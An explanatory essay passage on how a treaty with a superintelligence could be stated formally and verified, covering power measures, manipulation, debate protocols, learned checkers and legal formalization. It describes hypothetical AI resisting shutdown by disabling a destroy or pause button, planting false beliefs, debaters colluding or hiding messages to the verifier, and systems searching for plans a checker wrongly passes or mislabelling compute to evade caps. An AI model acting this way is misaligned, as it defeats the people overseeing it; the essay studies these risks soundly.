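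Their analysis of simple cases found other attractive behaviour. The robot would make binding commitments so that people could rely on its reactions, and would sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order. It would also avoid offering too many options. If a person's reliability as a chooser is β, the number of options that maximises the measure is about e^β − 1, which is 19 for β = 3. But by the same formula, the person would pick the option she wanted only about 53% of the time with 19 options, compared with 83% with five.

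Some of the results would be alarming in a treaty partner. The robot would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. It would normally leave a pause button working, but might disable that too if it considered itself very useful. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would make their goals harder to reach. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to call this behavior undesirable, because the robot would do these things only when they increased human power as the measure defines it. The behavior would clearly be undesirable in an agreement with a superintelligence, since people would want to keep the destroy button in case the system's estimate of its own usefulness was wrong.

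For Article 6, the parties would use the measure as a limit rather than a goal. Heitzig and Potham mention the option of requiring that long-term human power never fall below its starting level, but warn that this might be impossible to satisfy. For example, an earthquake could put the system in breach. The parties would also have to agree on a model of the world, a model of human behaviour, a set of possible goals and six numerical parameters. A verifier could then check the calculation, but not whether the models were good.

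The newer paper derives much of its formula from axioms, one of which requires the measure to treat all goals alike. This brings back the problem with counting, because seeing one's children counts no more than wearing red socks. The measure also ignores which goals people have, so their measured power would stay the same if a system persuaded everyone to want only to wear red socks.

### Manipulation

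A ban on manipulation would have to cover that case. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed existing definitions and found four conditions that they use in various combinations. Each has at least one fairly exact version, but none is ready to serve as a predicate:

| Condition | A fairly exact version | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
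| Incentive | In a causal diagram of its training, the system can raise its reward by changing the person | Which diagram is correct |
| Intent | The system had alternatives, and none served its goals better | How to find out its goals and beliefs |
| Covertness | The person does not know how the system is trying to influence her | How much she has to know, and about what |
| Harm | She is worse off than she would have been without the influence | Which changes are bad, and what "without the influence" means |

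Incentives are the easiest of these to define, but a system can have an incentive to manipulate people and never act on it. A system can also manipulate someone by accident. Requiring intent would exclude accidents, but researchers have no agreed way to measure intent. One proposed test is to change how the system's actions affect a person and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. If it does, it was probably planning for that influence. A superintelligence that recognized the test could choose not to adapt.

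There is no agreed test for covertness either. Researchers could ask people whether a system influenced them, but people may not know, and the question can prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any standard would fit every context, because a person may be unaware of how a system decides, how its makers trained it, or even that it is there. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) considers covertness a good proxy for manipulation on average but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires. For instance, a system can manipulate someone without hiding anything by openly making her feel guilty until she gives in.

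As in Article 5, harm must be measured against a baseline. People's opinions change even when nobody manipulates them, so some researchers compare the changes in a person's opinions with the "natural shifts" that would have occurred without the system. For a news recommender, "without the system" could mean showing stories at random, showing them in date order, using a competitor's system or using none. If people would have become more extreme without the system, whether making them more moderate harms them is a political question.

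Some writers avoid the question by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would forbid a program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises to help students learn, because its purpose is to change what students believe.

A simpler approach is to measure how far people's beliefs move. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards a hidden objective, and measures its effect by how much users' beliefs shift during a conversation. The measure suits an experiment in which the researchers gave the AI its hidden objective, but in a treaty, a limit on belief shifts would also forbid good teaching. It could not distinguish someone who mentions recent plane crashes to keep you off a safe flight from someone who warns you about a faulty plane, since both may say only true things and change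 your mind equally.

The idea of a hidden objective does suggest a more exact rule, which is that the system must give the same advice whether or not it stands to gain. Like the rule about the worker's religion, this one compares two runs of a program. A system could prove that it follows the rule if its interests were a separate input that the verifier could vary. Today's AI systems have no such input, because training spreads whatever goals they have across billions of numbers.

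### Negative rights as constraints

Drafters could require something narrower than respect for autonomy. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose that AI systems respect negative human rights, which protect people from interference. They leave out positive rights, such as the right to education, because they think the state is the natural provider of those. They would start with rights that already have wide support, such as the right to life and the protection of property.

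A system can respect any number of negative rights at once by doing nothing, as long as doing nothing is always permitted. The promises in Sen's paradox conflict because the agreement also obliges the system to act whenever both the prude and the lewd want a change. However, a system that never helped anyone would fully comply with an agreement that contained only negative rights.

Many negative rights are also easier to state exactly than "autonomy" is. Pattanaik and Xu's distinction between rights that depend on motives and rights that don't would help drafters choose among them. A right not to be arrested without a warrant forbids such an arrest whatever the reason, so a log of arrests and warrants is enough to check it. Checking a right not to be punished for criticizing the government requires finding out why someone was punished.

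Under Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal, which does not try to define each right in logic, an action complies with human rights if and only if a designated system of courts would judge that it does. The AI learns to predict the courts' rulings and rejects any plan that they would probably condemn, so the courts themselves would hear only a small minority of cases. This definition gives a definite verdict wherever the courts would reach one, but the AI's prediction does not prove what that verdict would be, and the method assumes that the AI can foresee the effects of its actions. Bajgar and Horenovsky present the proposal as a framework for future technical work and only a partial solution to AI safety.

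Even if the system complied perfectly, people could still give up their autonomy. A town might ask the system to choose its schools, then its budget, and finally its mayor, because the system's choices had always turned out well. Nobody would have interfered with anyone, but after a generation, no one in the town might know how to run it.

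## Formal terms that call on human judgement

If a town gradually hands its decisions to a system, no measure of options or power can settle whether its people have lost their autonomy, but other people could judge the case. Article 7 of the sample agreement relies on such judgement by letting a human panel decide when a term's meaning is in doubt. Drafters can keep an open-textured word such as "autonomy" in a formal statement by treating it as a question to the panel and using the panel's answer as an input.

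### A predicate with a question in it

Article 3 forbids the system to build anything that does the same job as a listed item. With a panel, the system has kept the article if the following is true for every item *i* in its log and every entry *j* on the prohibited list:

description(*i*) ≠ description(*j*) **and** panel("Does *i* do the same job as *j*?") = no

A computer can go through the pairs, compare the descriptions and combine the results. People only have to answer the question in quotation marks. In the theory, "panel" is an oracle, a function whose answers a program can use without knowing how they were produced. Researchers who formalize privacy law treat its subjective clauses in much the same way.

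Articles 4 to 6 can have the same form:

| Article | Computed from the record | Asked of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Prohibited items | Which items the system built, and whether any matches the list | "Does this item do the same job as that one?" |
| 4. Infrastructure | Which machines the system reached, and through which channels | "Is this more than an ordinary customer would do?" |
| 5. Harm | How a person's income and health differ from the agreed baseline | "Does this difference amount to harm?" |
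| 6. Autonomy | Which options the person had, and what the system told her | "Was the decision still hers?" |

The panel restores much of what a fixed predicate loses. Because it answers after a case comes up, it can deal with a device nobody foresaw. It can also ask what a rule is for, so it would presumably let Fuller's military truck stay in the park as a memorial. But a panel can't supply missing facts, such as how much electricity a town would have used at a lower price.

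The words "in doubt" need an exact meaning too. The simplest rule is that a term is in doubt whenever either party says so, but either party could then send the panel more questions than it could answer. At one question a minute, the trillion pairs in the earlier example for Article 3 would take the panel about 1.9 million years.

The system could instead predict the panel's answers and claim that they would all be "no". An ordinary interactive proof can't confirm this, because Shamir's theorem requires a full description of the calculation, and nobody has one for a panel. In the sum-check example, the verifier needed the value of a polynomial at (10, 4), an address that doesn't match any log entry. A panel can compare two devices, but it can't supply a value for an address that doesn't represent a pair of devices. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and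 Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem does not hold in general when calculations can consult an oracle. Its solution is to make two provers compete.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a competition in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and developers train both to win.

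"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to weigh only the last point on which the debaters still disagree, not all the arguments for and against each place.

The same method works for large counts. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers are below some huge number. She states the total for the whole range and for its lower and upper halves. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong too. Bob says which, and Alice divides that half again. Eventually they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Under Article 3, forty halvings would reduce a trillion pairs to one pair and one question for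 the panel.

Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in PSPACE by judging a debate. Their hope that debate will work in practice depends on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. In a small test, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels and was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. The test did not involve human judges or verbal arguments.

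Debate also gives a weaker guarantee than an interactive proof, which is sound against any prover. A debate is sound only if at least one debater is honestly trying to win. If both debaters are copies of the same superintelligence, they might do better by agreeing on a lie.

### One question for a million actions

With perfect play, an honest debater may need an exponential amount of computing. The 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids this. Suppose the system took a million actions last year, and Article 5 requires that the panel would find none of them harmful:

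1. The defender claims that the system complied. It writes out the whole check step by step, including the answer it expects from the panel to each question.
2. The challenger either accepts this or names one step as wrong.
3. The verifier looks only at that step. It repeats the step if it is a calculation, and puts it to the panel if it is a question.
4. The defender wins if the step is right, and the challenger wins if it is wrong.

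If the system complied, an honest defender makes no wrong step and can't lose. If the system didn't comply, at least one of the defender's steps is wrong, and an honest challenger can find it by checking them all, so one question to the panel is enough. The honest side needs little more computing power than the check takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

The verifier also has very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a calculation of *s* logical operations, the verifier needs to read only log₂ *s* + 3 bits of the debate. For a trillion operations, that is about 43 bits, 40 of which locate the disputed step.

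The protocol assumes that the panel would give the same answer to a question whenever it came up, and that the honest debater can predict this answer.

### Panels that disagree

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the defender state probabilities for panels whose answers vary. In their example, an AI reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out any study with a clear flaw. It might say that three quarters of people would consider a study flawed. If the challenger disputes this, the verifier asks many people, and the defender wins if the share who say "flawed" is close enough to three quarters.

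How precisely the verifier must measure the panel's split depends on how sensitive the final result is to the panel's answers. A calculation is *K*-Lipschitz if changing the probability of every answer by at most some amount changes the probability of the final result by at most *K* times that amount. The number of people to ask grows with *K*². With the constants in the 2023 paper and *K* = 1, the verifier must measure the split to within a sixth of a percentage point, which takes about 20 million answers. A tighter analysis might lower that figure, but any measurement that precise takes at least tens of thousands of answers.

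A promise never to do something is much more sensitive. Suppose each of the million actions has a one-in-a-million chance of being called harmful by the panel. The chance that the panel would call none harmful is then only 37%. *K* is about a million here, so asking *K*² people would be far more work than asking about every action. Drafters can largely avoid this problem by making the majority verdict of a large panel final on each question, because that verdict would hardly vary except where opinion is almost evenly split.

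### Obfuscated arguments

The 2023 protocol also requires the defender to write out every step in a form that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters then have to go back to dividing claims into parts, and the challenger has to say which part is false.

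A dishonest defender can make that impossible. Suppose *N* is the product of two very large primes, and the defender falsely claims that *N* is prime. The defender divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of *N* into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The challenger can use a quick test to show that *N* is not prime, so it knows that one of the ten claims must be false. But finding out which one would be a step towards factoring *N*, and no efficient method for that is publicly known. The challenger can only guess, and the chance that it picks the false claim in each of six rounds is one in a million.

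In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call such arguments obfuscated. They think a judge could learn to recognize the example with primes, but they found the same tactic in debates between people about physics. They could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that an honest debater could plausibly make, and that has about an even chance of being true if the dishonest debater's answer is wrong. The dishonest debater then argues from this sub-claim to the answer, and defends the sub-claim in the same way. After enough rounds, either the debater is defending something true or the argument rests on so many false assumptions that they could support almost anything.

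A judge has trouble telling such an argument from a long honest one. In both cases one debater says there must be a flaw somewhere but can't say where. Every step in the honest argument is right, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. Suppose the claim that a new crop will harm nobody depends on 10,000 steps about soil, insects and markets, and one of them is wrong. Checking a hundred steps at random would find the error only 1% of the time.

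### Prover and estimator

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require the challenger to find the flaw. A revision from July 2026 corrects an error in their main theorem. The protocol works as follows:

1. The prover divides the claim into sub-claims.
2. The estimator says how likely the sub-claims are to be true.
3. The prover picks one sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
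4. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until they reach a question that the panel can answer.

The prover earns points for predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and earns more when the errors are larger. Some of these errors appear as inconsistencies between consecutive rounds, and the panel's answer at the end can reveal another.

In the example with ten ranges, the estimator puts the number of ranges containing a factor at exactly one and gives each range a 10% chance of being it. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it can't reliably pick a range where this estimate is badly wrong. It therefore earns almost nothing, and the false claim fails.

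Under the guarantee, an honest prover can earn at least a known minimum score on average, however much computing power the estimator has, if the prover can answer every sub-question and its argument is stable. For any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average score low without needing vastly more computing power. But the extra computing power needed grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims per round. With ten, one factor in the formula is already about a billion, so the prover has to divide each claim into only a few parts.

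An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of studies support a drug and the conclusion needs only a majority, ρ is 4. If the conclusion needs every one of 1,000 steps to be right, ρ is 1,000. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. A system that had kept its promise under a treaty might therefore be unable to prove it.

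The protection against false claims also holds only on average over many questions. This may be enough for training an AI, but a treaty partner could answer 9,999 minor questions honestly and lie in answer to the one that mattered.

### Fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes this weakness for the same class of problems. Its protocol makes honesty the best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other side does. The challenger checks whether the defender's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if it is, the defender loses. Otherwise the challenger picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities it calculates from the argument's structure.

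Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. The defender says that 66 papers meet both conditions. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the defender is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random therefore has a slightly better than one-in-four chance of exposing an error. If the defender says that only 50 papers meet both conditions, a single error would overturn the claim, and the challenger can object that the argument is too fragile.

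For a five-level argument like the one with 66 papers, one run has at least a 1 in 4⁵ (1 in 1,024) chance of exposing a false claim. About 4,700 runs would expose it with 99% probability, and each run asks the panel at most one question. Asking every question at the lowest level would take 99⁵ questions, or about 9.5 billion.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can learn about the panel's judgement only by asking questions. This is a problem for Article 5, because the claim that none of a million actions was harmful has a ρ of a million. If the challenger can't tell where the harm is, checking that claim takes about a million questions.

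A margin would help. Suppose the article required that the panel would find fewer than 1% of the actions harmful, and the system said the true figure was 0.1%. If the system had broken the rule, at least one in 111 of the actions it called harmless would be harmful, so a few hundred questions would probably be enough to find one, however many actions there were. But this wording would let the system cause harm with almost 1% of its actions, and nobody would accept that if one action could kill thousands of people.

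### Panels that err or are open to persuasion

These protocols treat the panel's answers as correct. Article 7 makes those answers binding, but a panel might answer differently with more time or better information. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed as an open problem whether debate can still work if the oracle is wrong about some questions.

Debate makes rare errors more serious, because the debaters choose the question. A panel that is wrong about one question in 10,000 would make roughly a hundred errors over a million actions, and a dishonest challenger needs only one of them to defeat an honest defender. Random selection, as in Li and colleagues' protocol, gives the challenger less control, but the defender still writes the sub-claims and can look for wording that the panel misunderstands.

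Irving and colleagues also worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. Early evidence on whether debate helps judges was mixed. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), one experiment found no improvement in judges' accuracy and another found some.

A debater can influence the panel even when every verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies the 2023 protocol, which allows the defender's probabilities to be slightly off without penalty. A defender can use these deviations to tell the verifier something unrelated to the question. Each deviation conveys very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues suggest checking for deviations that persist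 over several rounds, which makes this particular strategy harder but doesn't rule out hidden messages.

A treaty panel would be a tempting target for manipulation, because its answers in small cases could shape what it later counts as harm. To limit this risk, the parties could show the panel only the disputed question, not the debate, but each question would then have to make sense on its own.

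### Learned predicates

A neural network trained to imitate the panel could answer most of the questions in its place. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, rank ways of specifying what counts as safe by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The right-hand column applies their levels to the sample agreement:

| Level | Form of the specification | In the sample agreement |
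|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No articles |
| 1 | Human judges go by their intuitions | The panel judges the system's conduct as a whole |
| 2 | A black-box AI interprets ordinary language | An AI reads Article 5 and applies it |
| 3 | People write formal rules for limited properties | Article 1's cap on computing |
| 4 | Formal logic uses neural networks for some human concepts | Article 5, with a network that recognizes harm |
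| 5 | AI writes formal rules in parts, and people audit every part | Article 5, with an AI-written definition that people have checked |
| 6 | People write formal rules for safety in general | Complete hand-written definitions for Articles 3 to 6 |
| 7 | A formal statement covers everything people might want | No further articles needed |

A predicate with a panel has the same structure as level 4, with people in place of the network. To replace the people, the parties might collect 10,000 panel answers and train a network on them. Unlike the panel, the network is a calculation that anyone can write down, so Shamir's theorem applies again. A single prover could show that the network classifies all million actions as harmless, without a debate or consulting the panel. But the proof would be about the network, and the panel might disagree with the network's classifications.

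The network is least reliable in cases unlike those it learned from. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many learned models are confidently wrong in new situations, and that powerful AI is likely to create such situations. More data may not help, because several rules can fit the same data. If people complained about every harmful action in the training data and about none of the harmless ones, the network could learn to recognize complaints instead of harm. A system could then satisfy the network by preventing complaints.

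Even rare errors matter if the system looks for them. Suppose the network wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand. A system that tries a million harmful plans will find about a thousand that pass. It can run this search in private because it needs a copy of the network to prove anything about the network's outputs. Sending doubtful cases to the panel would not catch the harmful plans that the network passes with high confidence.

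### An AI that interprets the treaty

At level 2, an AI reads the treaty itself. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build their AI agents to follow instructions except where this would breach a designated treaty. It considers two ways for an agent to interpret the text. The agent could apply the default rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which require reading a treaty in good faith and giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Alternatively, states could write special rules of interpretation for the treaty and set up a body to settle disputes.

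An AI that followed the Vienna rules could consider a rule's purpose, as a panel can, and could answer far more questions. If the parties agreed on one version of the AI, a prover could prove which answer it had given. But the Vienna rules set no exact weights for ordinary wording and purpose, so two competent interpreters can disagree, and no proof can show that either is wrong.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models followed their developers' published rules, with a model from the same developer as judge. Anthropic's model passed about 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Some failures came from how the judge read the rules. One of OpenAI's rules told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. Judges marked several models as breaking this rule for explaining how to perform CPR, which can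 save a life. Newer models may read such a rule more sensibly, but its two instructions can still conflict.

The system is a party to the sample agreement, so it would benefit from reading its own obligations leniently. The parties could appoint a separate AI as interpreter, but if that AI were weaker, the system could search for actions the interpreter misjudged, as it could with a learned predicate. They could also let people hear appeals against the interpreter's readings, but that would bring back the panel and the need to choose which few of a trillion questions to ask it.

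## How much of a legal text survives formalization

Nobody has signed a treaty with a superintelligence, so we can't measure how much of one a proof system could handle. But people have formalized other legal texts, including two American privacy laws, a speed limit and parts of a copyright act. Their results give a rough idea of how much of a legal text can be made exact. They also show how often two people who formalize the same rule end up with different predicates.

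### Two privacy laws in logic

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) limits when American hospitals, doctors and insurers may share patients' information. *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) expresses HIPAA's rules on transmitting information as logical formulas. It does the same for the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), which protects bank customers. With the legal text and explanations, the formulas fill about 120 pages.

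The HIPAA part has 84 clauses. Of these, 58 permit a transmission, 7 forbid one unless some condition is met, and 19 are exceptions. The clauses combine like this:

lawful = (permission 1 **or** permission 2 **or** …) **and** (condition 1 **and** condition 2 **and** …)

One HIPAA clause lets a doctor send a patient's records to another doctor for treatment. If the records are psychotherapy notes, a second clause usually also requires the patient's authorization. GLBA's 15 clauses contain no permissions, so a bank may send anything the act does not forbid. The sample agreement also allows anything it does not forbid.

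The researchers chose which parts of the laws to attempt, which makes formalizing all 84 clauses less of an achievement. They left out sections that make abstract demands, such as a GLBA section about ensuring "the security and confidentiality of customer records". Their longer report, *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws* (2010), explains that these sections do not state operational requirements and so cannot be formalized in their model. A term such as "The system does no harm to people" is much more like the omitted sections than the formalized ones.

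A clause can also become a formula without becoming something a computer can decide. HIPAA lets a hospital tell the police about a patient's death if it suspects a crime. In the formula, the suspicion is a predicate with no definition, and a person has to say whether it is true. DeYoung and colleagues estimated how much human work each clause would need every time someone sent information:

| Human work per transmission | HIPAA clauses | GLBA clauses |
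|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 8 |
| A little, by a trained person who is not an expert | 30 | 4 |
| More, by a medical or legal expert | 37 | 3 |

### Which conditions people still have to check

In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) counted 881 individual conditions in the HIPAA formulas. A computer could decide 303 of them from a hospital's logs and databases, and the other 578 needed a person. Garg and colleagues estimated that a little redesign, such as standard message formats, would let the computer decide another 402, leaving 176 conditions, or 20% of the total, for people.

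Even then, only 17 of the 84 clauses would need no human input at all. The average clause has about ten conditions, and a computer can't settle a clause by itself if even one of them needs a person. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of being automatic, only about a tenth of ten-condition clauses would be fully automatic. The actual share is 20%, because the conditions that need a person are concentrated in certain clauses.

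The conditions left to people are mostly about purposes, beliefs and the content of messages. *Understanding and Protecting Privacy* (Datta, Blocki and colleagues) calls purposes and beliefs subjective because no log or database contains them. A log can show that a hospital sent a file to a laboratory, but not that it sent the file for treatment.

Redesign often moves human judgement to an earlier stage instead of removing it. DeYoung and colleagues use the example of the privacy notice that banks must send their customers every year. If a bank's lawyers approve one standard text, the computer only has to check that each customer received it. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the sender labels each message with the kind of information it contains, and the computer reads the label. They acknowledge that a label may be wrong. This would matter much more in a treaty, where the party that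 writes the labels might want to hide a breach, for example by mislabelling "capabilities" computing to evade a cap on it.

Garg and colleagues also designed a program that does the automatic part of an audit. It treats every condition as true, false or unknown, settles what it can, and returns a shorter formula containing only the unknown conditions. Suppose a hospital must answer a patient's request for her records at the earliest feasible time, and within 30 days. Alice asks on day 3, and Bob sends her a message on day 11. The program finds in the log that Bob works in the records department, that his message went to Alice, and that day 11 is within the limit. It leaves three questions for an auditor:

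- Does the message contain Alice's records?
- Was it infeasible to answer her on day 3?
- Was it infeasible to answer her on day 7, the only day in between with an entry in the log?

They proved that however the log grows after this step, it satisfies the original rule if and only if it satisfies the shorter formula. The step is a good model for Article 7 of the sample agreement, because the human panel would receive a few specific questions instead of a whole dispute.

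The published version of this work, *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), reports that the program ran fast enough for practical use. But the test used simulated logs, and the 20% figure counts conditions in the text of the law, not questions that come up in practice. Garg and colleagues note that without real data they could not measure how often each clause applies. If most of a hospital's messages depended on their purpose, its auditors would have far more to do than the 20% suggests.

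Datta and colleagues describe a second program to help with that work. It learns from past audits how often people should check each kind of case on a limited budget. Both programs look for violations after the fact, which suits hospitals because doctors in an emergency cannot wait for someone to approve their reasons for opening a file. It would suit a treaty much less if a single breach could be irreversible.

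### Gaps that the formulas exposed

Writing the laws in logic also revealed places where the text was unclear or seemed not to achieve its purpose. Under one GLBA clause, a company that receives customer data from a bank may pass it to another outside company only if the bank could lawfully have sent it there directly. Suppose the bank sends data to company A, which lawfully passes it to company B. If B then sends it to company C, the clause does not apply, because B did not get the data from a bank. DeYoung and colleagues consider this a loophole and wrote a second formula that covers any data originating at a bank, however many companies have handled it since.

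The clause therefore has two exact versions, one that follows its wording and one that follows its apparent purpose. The timing is also unclear, since the clause may refer to whether the bank could lawfully send the data to C today or at some earlier time. DeYoung and colleagues chose the present-day reading because the text doesn't mention time.

HIPAA has a similar gap. It lets hospitals give information to a public health authority for the purpose of controlling disease, but doesn't say whether the authority may later use it for something else. A strict reading protects patients better, but if a doctor sends a blood sample to a laboratory for analysis and forgets to mention billing, it would bar the laboratory from using the patient's details to send a bill, and the laboratory might not do the analysis.

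Drafters can benefit from these discoveries even if nobody uses the formalization in a proof. Treaty negotiators could settle such questions before signing, while both sides still had a reason to compromise.

### One speed limit and 52 programs

A single team translated the privacy laws. Testing how much the result depends on the translator requires several people to formalize the same rule separately. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, Greg Conti and John Nelson tried this with a speed limit and presented the results at a conference on robotics and law, covered in Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

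The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* describes an experiment in which 52 programmers, working separately, were asked to write software to issue speeding tickets. They all used the same speed limits and the same record of a car's speed during an hour-long commute. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

The programmers had to make choices that the law leaves open. In a passage reproduced in Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the researchers ask whether each reading above the limit is a separate offence or a continuous series of them is one offence, and whether it matters how long the speeding lasts. Suppose the limit is 50 and a sensor takes one reading a second. A car drives at 52 for 120 seconds, slows to 49 for one second, and then drives at 58 for 60 seconds. Counting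 each reading above the limit gives 180 offences, while counting each continuous series gives two.

| Rule in the program | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One ticket for each reading above 50 | 180 |
| One ticket for each continuous stretch above 50 | 2 |
| The same, but a dip of less than 5 seconds does not end a stretch | 1 |
| One ticket for each continuous stretch above 60, to allow a margin | 0 |

All four rules are exact, and a prover could show that any of them had produced the right number of tickets. None is obviously a misreading of "do not exceed 50".

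The programmers' instructions affected the results of the experiment. Shay and colleagues told some programmers to follow the letter of the law and others to follow its intent, and gave a third group a detailed specification that had passed legal review. The specification reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it.

None of the programmers had legal training, but coders who did also produced differing translations in Alice Witt and colleagues' *Converting Copyright Legislation into Machine-Executable Code* (2021). Over two weeks, these coders independently translated the same provisions of Australia's copyright act into a formal language. Their versions were much more alike when they had first agreed on a list of key terms. Even then, they interpreted some provisions differently and wrote their rules at different levels of detail.

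Article 1 of the sample agreement, which caps computing at *C* units a month, would cause the same kind of disagreement. Suppose *C* is 100, and the system uses 30 units in the first half of March, 60 in the second half, 60 in the first half of April and 30 in the second half. It uses 90 units in each calendar month, so it complies if that is what "month" means. If "month" means any period of thirty days, the system breaks the agreement by using about 120 units from mid-March to mid-April. A coder might choose either meaning without noticing the ambiguity.

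The parties can prevent this by signing the program as well as the sentence, and stating that the program prevails if they conflict. The program may still be a bad one, so the parties should test it on awkward cases before they sign.

A program also removes discretion that may have been useful. In the speeding experiment, hills pushed the car above the limit even though the driver had set the cruise control exactly at the limit. Many police officers would ignore that. The Oxford Uehiro Centre asks whether legislators pass rules like speed limits on the assumption, or even in the hope, that the police will miss some offences. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015), Hartzog, Conti and colleagues argue that some inefficiency and indeterminacy in automated enforcement is worth preserving.

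The argument for leniency is persuasive for traffic law but weaker for a treaty with a superintelligence, because the stronger party could exploit any leniency it could predict. A complete log would still record every trivial breach, such as exceeding the computing cap by one unit. The drafters would therefore have to decide in advance which breaches matter and what the consequences should be.

### Translation by language models

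Language models can do much of the translation into logic that DeYoung and colleagues did by hand. Amazon sells a service that does this for companies that want to check a chatbot's answers against their own policies. Its researchers describe the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless and colleagues, 2025).

A language model translates the policy document into logic, and people can inspect and correct the result. To check a statement such as "This customer is entitled to a refund", the system translates it into logic too. Where accuracy matters most, the system makes several translations and uses a logic program to test whether they are equivalent. In Amazon's tests, soundness exceeded 99%, meaning the system almost never marked an invalid statement as valid.

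That result is impressive, but it doesn't measure how much of a policy can be formalized, because a system could achieve perfect soundness by never declaring anything valid. The result also doesn't show whether the logic matches the policy's intended meaning.

Suppose a model translates the rule about Alice's request as "The hospital answers within 30 days." This is valid logic, and a proof checker would accept a proof that the hospital obeyed it. But the translation omits "at the earliest feasible time", so a hospital that could have answered on day 4 but waited until day 29 would satisfy it while breaking the original rule.

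Comparing several translations catches some of these mistakes. If each translation independently has a 10% chance of dropping the phrase, the chance that all three do is one in a thousand. But the errors may not be independent. "Feasible" is hard to define, so all three translations might leave it out for the same reason, and comparing them would not reveal the omission.

When translations differ, the logic program can find a specific case that they treat differently, such as an answer on day 29. This helps drafters, who can usually decide a specific case more reliably than they can read a page of formulas.

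Another test is to apply the translated rules to cases with known answers. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) used a set of tax cases in *Enabling Equitable Access to Trustworthy Financial Reasoning* and found that translating the tax rules into logic in advance, and showing the language model similar cases already in logical form, greatly improved its results. Treaty drafters could create test cases by putting worked examples in the text. For example, MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence lists several kinds of computer that count as a "covered chip cluster", and any translation that classified one of them differently would be wrong.

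Even a perfect translation reproduces the faults of the text. A model that translated GLBA faithfully would preserve the loophole for company B, because silently closing it would change the law. A useful tool would point out the gap and let the parties decide.

### Sorting MIRI's draft treaty

A privacy law is only a rough guide to a treaty, so we also examine a treaty text. The closest available one is MIRI's fifteen-article draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It. It would bind states rather than an AI and create an inspection agency. Nobody seems to have measured how much of it could be formalized, so the count below is our own.

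We counted paragraphs that require or forbid something of the states that sign, or of people and companies within them. This excludes four articles that define terms or govern the agency's structure, its reviews and amendments to the treaty. It also excludes paragraphs that only grant permission, state an aim, direct the agency or refer to another article. That leaves 33 paragraphs, which we sorted by asking two questions:

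1. Could a clerk with complete records decide whether a state had complied, without judging what any word means? If so, the paragraph can be computed from a record.
2. If not, could a human panel decide each case from the same records? If so, the paragraph can be computed once the panel has answered.

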